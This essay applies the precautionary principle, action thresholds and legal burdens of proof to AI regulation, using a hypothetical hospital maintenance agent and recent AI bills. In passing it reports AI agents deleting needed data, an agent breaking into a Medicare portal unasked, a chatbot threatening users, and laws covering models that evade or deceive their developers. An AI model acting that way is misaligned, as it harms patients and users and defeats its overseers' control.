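The precautionary principle is meant for decisions that people have to make before harm is proven. It has strong and weak versions. Governments adopted a weak one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that uncertainty about a serious or irreversible threat to the environment should not be an excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. Few people object to this, but it only rules out demanding certainty, so someone could still require a 30% probability of harm before acting.

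Strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity that might cause serious harm until there is good evidence that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that such a rule would forbid every option, including doing nothing. Strict rules for approving medicines keep some dangerous drugs off the market, but patients may die waiting for useful ones. An AI agent that maintains hospital computers might delete something vital, but without it the hospitals might be slower to fix security flaws. Sunstein said that people who think the principle favours one side have usually stopped looking at the dangers of the other.

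This objection is decisive against applying the strong version of the precautionary principle to every risk. But Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the costs and dangers of the precaution.

In 2014, Nassim Taleb and four co-authors proposed another way to narrow the precautionary principle: apply it only to "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone, and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms. People can recover from a local disaster and learn from it, they argued, but after a total loss there are no later gains to offset it. If a society keeps taking a risk of ruin that never shrinks, ruin eventually becomes almost certain, however small the risk is each time.

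By this test, an agent that can reach one hospital calls for ordinary analysis, while one that could disable every hospital in the world might call for precaution. But ruin is not inevitable if the risk shrinks fast enough. A risk of 1% in the first decade that halves each decade after never adds up to more than 2%. The principle also needs a way to exclude imaginary threats. Taleb and his co-authors applied it to genetically modified crops, and critics doubted that these could ruin the world.

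The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a version in 2006 that addresses this problem directly. It starts from the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Fifty years earlier, Jeffrey had called a close relative of this rule far too cautious for general use, but suspected that it was right in some situations and said that nobody had explained which. Gardiner, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, would use maximin when all of these conditions hold:

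- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The condition that outcomes be realistic is especially useful in the dispute about AI because it sets a minimum standard of evidence without requiring a probability. Without this condition, anyone following maximin would have to guard against the worst disaster anyone could imagine. Gardiner did not fully define "realistic", but one reasonable interpretation is that an outcome is realistic if each step towards it either has happened somewhere or follows from something we have good reason to believe, and nothing we know of prevents the steps from happening together.

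The hospital story does fairly well by this standard. AI agents have deleted data that people needed, and a fault in one telephone switch has spread to other switches across a network. The weakest step is from a widespread outage to mass deaths, because hospitals have manual procedures and no software error has killed people on that scale. An alien invasion fails at the first step, since nobody has found any aliens. A superintelligence that exterminates humanity falls in between. AI systems can already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove and break into computers without being asked, but nobody has seen one that could overpower humanity or would persist in trying.

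A believer who can't describe a catastrophe in detail can still meet Gardiner's condition by showing that the general kind of catastrophe is realistic. For example, "some mistake by an agent that controls hundreds of hospitals" could qualify even if nobody can say which mistake, but "something terrible involving AI" couldn't, because it has no steps to examine. A sceptic who rejects the hospital claim has to explain why a particular step is unrealistic, not just point out that the exact mistake is unknown.

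Gardiner's condition gives people something they can investigate, because we can often find out whether something similar has happened before, even when we can't tell whether its probability is one in 1,000 or one in a million. People will still disagree about borderline cases, and there is some truth in the objection that "unrealistic" only means "very improbable", so that Gardiner has brought back the cut-off without saying what it is.

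Meeting this condition is not enough to justify every precaution, because the other conditions matter too. Many people care a great deal about the cures and wealth that AI might bring, so a total ban would make them give up more than Gardiner's principle allows. The worst case under a ban could also be unacceptable, if AI would have prevented some other disaster. A limit on how many hospitals one AI agent can change in an hour fits the conditions much better, because the hospitals would lose very little.

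### When to buy evidence first

People who are unsure can also gather more evidence before they decide. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes a standard medical approach with two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, a doctor should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between the two, where the chance that the result will change the decision justifies the test's cost and risks.

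The $10 trillion measure has a threshold of 0.25%, so someone with a credence of 0.3% should take it if they have to choose now, for an expected net benefit of $2 trillion. Now suppose a large study has a 10% chance of raising their credence to 2.1% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.1%. If their credence rises, the measure has an expected net benefit of $74 trillion. If it falls, they can skip the measure and save the $10 trillion. Before counting the cost of the study, doing it first is worth 10% of $74 trillion, or $7.4 trillion. That is $5.4 trillion more than acting now, so they should be willing to pay up to $5.4 trillion for the study.

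The same study would be useless for deciding on the $10 billion programme, because more evidence helps only if some possible result would change the decision. Both 0.1% and 2.1% are far above that programme's threshold of 2.5 in a million, so the programme should go ahead either way.

Waiting can also make it impossible to act later. If the $10 trillion measure has an 80% chance of becoming impossible before the study is finished, waiting is worth about $1.5 trillion, compared with $2 trillion for acting now. In this example, waiting is better only if that chance is below about 73%. For the cheap programme, a 1% chance of losing the option lowers the value of waiting by about $120 billion, twelve times the programme's price.

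Some decisions about AI are very hard to reverse. After a company publishes the numbers that make up a model, nobody can recall every copy. A hospital that gives its maintenance to an agent may lose the staff who knew how to do the work. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this matters, using the example of developing a natural area. If people wait, they can still develop it later, but once they develop it, they can't restore it if they learn that it was more valuable than they thought. Keeping the choice open therefore has value in itself. Jones cites similar work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible.

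Precautions can also cause irreversible harm. If a halt to AI research delays a cure by five years, people will die whom the cure would have saved. A temporary limit on what an agent can access is much easier to undo, so it requires less evidence than a permanent ban.

Casper and colleagues think the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. Rules that require companies to report incidents, for example, are fairly cheap and produce evidence for later decisions. They also warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to postpone regulation, as in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s.

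A call for more evidence is easier to trust if it comes with a specific study, a deadline and some protection in the meantime. A hospital group could reasonably postpone a decision about an AI agent until it has tested its emergency backups, as long as the agent can't delete any logins before then. It would be a mistake to give the agent full access and wait to see whether a disaster happened.

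## Who has to prove what, in debate and in law

Action thresholds help people who can roughly agree on a probability. When people can't agree on one, the outcome often depends on which side has to prove its case. Suppose a software company wants to give its agent full control of a hospital group's logins, and an engineer at one of the hospitals objects. Neither can prove whether the agent will ever delete something vital. The agent therefore gets control if the engineer has to prove danger, but not if the company has to prove safety.

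### Two burdens of proof

Lawyers distinguish two duties that people often confuse. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence to make a question worth deciding. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the question is still undecided after both sides have presented their evidence. In most of the United States, someone on trial for assault who claims self-defence must first point to some evidence of it. The prosecution then has to disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt.

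A sceptic who says there is no evidence that AI agents do dangerous things nobody asked for is claiming that believers have not met the burden of production. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal is such evidence. A sceptic who says the evidence doesn't show that mass deaths are likely is claiming that believers have not met the burden of persuasion, and could be right even if every reported incident is genuine. Believers confuse the two burdens when they reply that nobody can prove AI is safe. That reply works only if sceptics bear the burden of persuasion, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

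Each side tends to assume that the other has to prove its case. Sceptics compare AI to a defendant who is innocent until proven guilty, and believers compare it to a drug that its maker must test before selling. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, compared with about 9% of their claims about present facts. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, against 5.47 for optimistic ones. Perhaps the pessimists felt they had to argue their case more fully, though the difference is small.

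### Andreessen's questions

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023, Marc Andreessen asked people who fear that AI will destroy humanity what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know when we are getting into a danger zone. He complained that they mainly answered that he couldn't prove AI wouldn't destroy humanity.

That answer is bad because it applies equally to an alien invasion. The questions are fair, and believers can give better answers. For example, they can predict that the worst failures will spread further as agents gain wider access. The same questions apply to Andreessen's own forecast that AI will save the world.

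Sceptics often add the maxim, popularised by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Someone who starts with a credence of one in 10,000 in human extinction from AI does need extraordinary evidence to think it as likely as not, because the evidence would have to be about 10,000 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. But people can have reason to act against a disaster they think is much less likely than that. In the earlier example, a $10 trillion measure was worth its cost above a probability of 0.25%, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25 would raise this person's credence to that level. The threshold for the $10 billion programme was 2.5 in a million, which is below their starting credence, so they should already support it.

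The maxim also works only if people agree on which claim is extraordinary. Andreessen thinks the extraordinary claim is that software could turn on its makers, while Yudkowsky would say it is that people can build something far more capable than themselves and stay in control of it.

### Restricting freedom and imposing risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give a political reason for putting the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They appeal to the principle that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI has to justify this to the people it restricts, and if its reason is a forecast, the forecaster has to provide the justification. They call the burden "asymmetric" because advocates of restrictions rely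 on high estimates. They say low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

This is a strong argument against a ban based on a guess. But patients whose hospital depends on an AI agent have not agreed to the risk either, and the company exposing them to it is also acting on a controversial belief, that the agent is safe enough. Few people would let a factory keep pouring an untested chemical into a river until the people downstream proved it poisonous. The principle is also a much weaker argument against rules that hardly restrict anyone, such as a duty to report accidents.

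The opposite view is that developers should have to show their systems are safe, because they create the risk, profit from it and know most about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 that neither the public nor lawmakers have any real insight into what the most advanced models can do. They asked for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, adds that Congress has already tried letting social media companies regulate themselves, and that this failed.

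Courts have long considered which side has the information. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and hit a man in the street. He couldn't say how it had happened. The court reasoned that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, and left it to the owner to show otherwise.

A developer may know more about its system than anyone else and still have no idea how it will fail. Developers' knowledge is a good reason to make them disclose it (a burden of production), but a weaker reason to make them prove that nothing unforeseen will happen (a burden of persuasion). Anyone who wants to put the burden of persuasion on developers has to argue mainly that they create the risk.

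### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from AI. That month seventeen researchers, including Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, because a law written without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. Newsom vetoed the bill five days after the paper was published and said that policy must be based on empirical evidence and science.

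Casper and colleagues replied that too high a standard can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it to themselves. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about letting engineers record dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues also say that five of the 17 researchers had business affiliations that the statement did not disclose. Those affiliations are a reason to read the statement more carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

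Casper and colleagues would set different standards of evidence for two types of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and process rules limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule helps produce the missing knowledge.

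They list 15 process measures, including registering powerful models with the government, documenting how to shut them down, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count, as of February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute that studies AI.

Process rules are well suited to unforeseen dangers because they can be written without naming the danger. Suppose hospitals had to report every login that an AI agent deleted without a person's approval. Someone reading the reports might notice that the emergency logins were gone before the power failed, even if the rule's writers had never thought about emergency logins.

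Developers may object that these measures are a burden and could lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to take the most demanding ones, and that if the information later persuades lawmakers to go further, policy is following the evidence. A more serious problem is that a form collects answers only to the questions on it. A company could answer every question honestly and still leave out a serious fault that nobody there knows about.

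The two groups disagree less than their tone suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend transparency, a registry and reports of harm. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* says that many of the same researchers explained in a later *Science* paper how policymakers can expand the evidence base now. The two groups still disagree mostly about how much governments should compel companies to do before governments know more.

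A possible compromise is to agree on restrictions in advance and apply them only when tests reveal a dangerous ability. In an example from the newsletter Transformer, a company whose model could give useful advice to terrorists would have to make sure that even a determined user couldn't get that advice. This compromise addresses the complaint that rules come before evidence, and it stops companies from asking for more evidence once a test has found the danger. But someone has to name the ability beforehand. For unforeseen accidents, restrictions could instead depend on how much an agent can affect. Stricter rules might apply, for instance, to any agent that can change systems at more than ten hospitals.

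### What has to be foreseeable in negligence

Courts often have to decide whether people should pay for harm whose details they could not have predicted. In English law, someone who sues for negligence has to show that the kind of harm was reasonably foreseeable, but doesn't usually have to show that anyone could have foreseen how it happened.

The leading case on whether a kind of harm was foreseeable began in 1951, when a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Hot metal set fire to floating cotton waste, which ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. In 1961 the Privy Council, a court in London that heard appeals from Australia, ruled that the company operating the ship did not have to pay for the fire. The company should have known that oil would foul the wharf, but on the evidence in that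 case it could not have known that this oil would burn on water.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) concerned harm that came about in an unforeseeable way. Workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and one of the lamps fell down the hole. Paraffin vapour exploded and severely burned one of the boys, who was eight. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords reversed their decision because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child.

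The outcome depends a lot on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a factory worker accidentally knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals. The heat made the cover release steam, which nobody knew could happen, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim, holding that an eruption was a different kind of accident from a splash, although a splash could have given him similar burns.

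If the hospital accident came to court, the families' lawyers would cite *Hughes* and argue that anyone could foresee patients dying after an agent disabled a hospital's computers, even if nobody had thought of the emergency logins. The company's lawyers would cite *Doughty* and argue that a failure weeks later, during a power cut, was a different kind of accident. Neither case would help someone who had predicted only "something terrible involving AI".

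The fire in Sydney led to a second case because it had also damaged two ships, whose owners sued separately. This time the evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known there was a small risk of fire. The wharf's owners had good reason not to argue this in the first case, since it would have made their own welders look careless. In 1966 the Privy Council held the company liable. It said that a reasonable person can ignore a small risk if avoiding it would be expensive, but that there was nothing to gain from spilling the oil. The judges didn't calculate anything, but their reasoning resembles an action threshold, because a smaller risk is enough to justify a less expensive precaution.

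Negligence law is poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe. Plaintiffs normally carry both burdens and can sue only after the harm has happened. A company also can't pay more in damages than it is worth, however many people have died.

### Foreseeability in the new AI laws

California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most powerful models will contribute to a disaster. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition doesn't require anyone to foresee the exact sequence of events, but the incident has to involve a model doing one of the following:

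- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The hospital accident probably doesn't fit any of these, because the agent has permission to delete logins, isn't trying to harm anyone, and doesn't evade control. A developer could therefore obey the law without assessing this risk, even if such an accident might kill 10,000 people.

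SB 53 mostly creates burdens of production. Large developers have to publish their methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow those methods, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They don't have to persuade anyone that a model is safe before they release it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

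The Great American AI Act, a federal draft, would not require the harm to come from a single incident, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This would matter if copies of one agent made the same mistake at 200 hospitals over several months and killed one patient at each. The draft would also count some critical safety incidents in which nobody was harmed. The eroded O-rings on the early shuttle flights were a warning of that sort, and near misses may be the best evidence available about a disaster that has never happened. Unlike the state laws, however, the draft leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

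The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a description of the catastrophe. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. The risks they must consider include weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

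The code uses scenarios as a tool for analysing a risk, and doesn't treat a danger as unreal because its scenario is weak. It therefore doesn't clearly support sceptics who refuse to worry about a danger that nobody can describe. It also calls for open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody expected. Companies then have to decide that the risks are acceptable before they go ahead, which puts some of the burden of persuasion on them, although they largely write their own criteria for what is acceptable.

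### When the developer has to prove safety

American drug law shows how much a default can matter. Under a 1938 law, a company had to send safety data to the regulator but could start selling a new drug after 60 days if the regulator did not object. Congress reversed this default in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Companies must now wait for the regulator's approval and show that a drug works, not only that it is safe.

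An approved drug can still have rare fatal side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none dies from it, the rule of three excludes only a death rate above about one in 1,000. That may be good enough for people with a serious disease, especially as doctors can stop prescribing the drug if problems appear later. The same level of evidence would be far too weak for an AI agent whose first serious failure could affect every hospital in a country.

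Some industries can't run trials like these, so their regulators ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain introduced them for offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Since the 1990s, the regulator has had to accept an operator's safety case before the operator can run a platform. The operator has to find out what could go wrong on its own platform, which may include things that no rule mentions, so following a list of rules isn't enough.

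British law also requires operators to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, this has meant taking a precaution unless the operator can show that its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose "grossly" means more than three times. In the earlier example, a rule that a person must approve every deletion of a hospital login cost $20 million a year and prevented 80% of accidents that would each kill 100,000 people. If the annual risk of such an accident is one in 8,000, the expected loss is 12.5 lives a year, or $12.5 million at $1 million per life, and the rule prevents $10 million of that. At that value per life, the rule costs twice its benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it, but this standard would require the hospitals to adopt it.

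A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger because they assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of successful flying. A developer who has to argue for safety may look only for evidence that supports the argument.

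In the United States, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would check the models. The bill was still a proposal on 4 December 2026.

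Two other proposals would divide the burden differently. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Depending on the final wording, the families in the hospital example might not need to prove that anyone could have foreseen the accident. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its July version relied heavily on process rules, such as reports on each model's abilities and risks, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office.

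An earlier draft had nearly the opposite default to the MONITOR Act. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains that if a private verifier found a model too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it. The company could go ahead unless someone persuaded a judge to stop it. The same article, which supports the draft, says that the government can't run the tests itself because they don't exist yet. That is a problem for licensing too, because a regulator without good tests has to refuse every model or approve some without knowing whether they are safe.

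### Judge Weeramantry's dissent

The International Court of Justice considered a similar problem in 1995, after France announced that it would resume underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific. New Zealand feared that the explosions would release radioactive material into the sea, so it asked the court to reopen an earlier case. The court refused by 12 votes to 3, mainly because the earlier case concerned atmospheric tests.

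In his dissent, Judge Christopher Weeramantry pointed out that a country may be unable to prove that another country threatens irreversible damage to the environment, because the country causing the danger may hold most of the information. He saw the precautionary principle as the legal solution to this problem. In his view, New Zealand had met its burden of production by bringing enough evidence to require an answer, and France then had the burden of persuasion, which meant showing that the tests were safe.

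Weeramantry's approach is a promising model for AI dangers that people can foresee only in general terms. The person raising the alarm has to bring real evidence, which rules out warnings of alien invasion, but doesn't have to describe exactly how the disaster will happen. The approach also doesn't depend on the warning being correct. France stopped testing in 1996 and let international scientists study the atolls. In 1998 they reported that they expected no detectable effects on health, but nobody outside France could have been confident of that in 1995.

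In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the precautionary principle and the human right to life, and say it exists even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is.

Their conclusion goes further than the courts have. Weeramantry's opinion was a dissent, so it isn't binding. In a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the same court said that a precautionary approach might help it interpret the two countries' treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the principle requires. Even if states have a duty to regulate, it is unclear whether they must license every advanced model or could simply require companies to report incidents.

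### What each default costs

Suppose 1,000 AI systems are ready for use in hospitals, and 10 of them would cause a serious accident. If developers have to prove safety, regulators reject nine of the dangerous systems but also 198 of the 990 safe ones. If regulators have to prove danger, they reject only three dangerous systems and five safe ones. Making developers prove safety prevents six more accidents but keeps 193 more safe systems out of hospitals. This is worth doing only if an average accident does more than about 32 times as much harm as an average safe system does good. That is unlikely for software that schedules appointments, but quite possible for an agent that can lock every hospital in a country out of its computers.

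These numbers are invented, and real costs are hard to measure. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law, and blamed the law for most of the fall. Critics replied that the decline had started earlier and happened in other countries too. Officials who can refuse approval are likely to be too cautious, since everyone can see the victims of a bad drug but nobody can name the patients who died because a company never developed a drug. Large companies can also afford the paperwork more easily than small ones, so requiring approval may reduce competition.

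If critics have to prove danger, developers have less reason to look for it. A company that searches for faults may create documents its opponents can use in court, while a company that doesn't search can honestly say it knew of no problem. The proof needed to protect everyone else then comes from the harm done in the first accidents. People may accept this for small accidents, but not for one from which a country could never recover.

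Governments already place the burden of proof differently for different machines. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government generally has to show a defect before it can force a recall. Aircraft makers need a certificate before a new design can carry passengers. The Boeing 737 MAX had one, but the regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing employees and did not fully understand the software that later caused two crashes.
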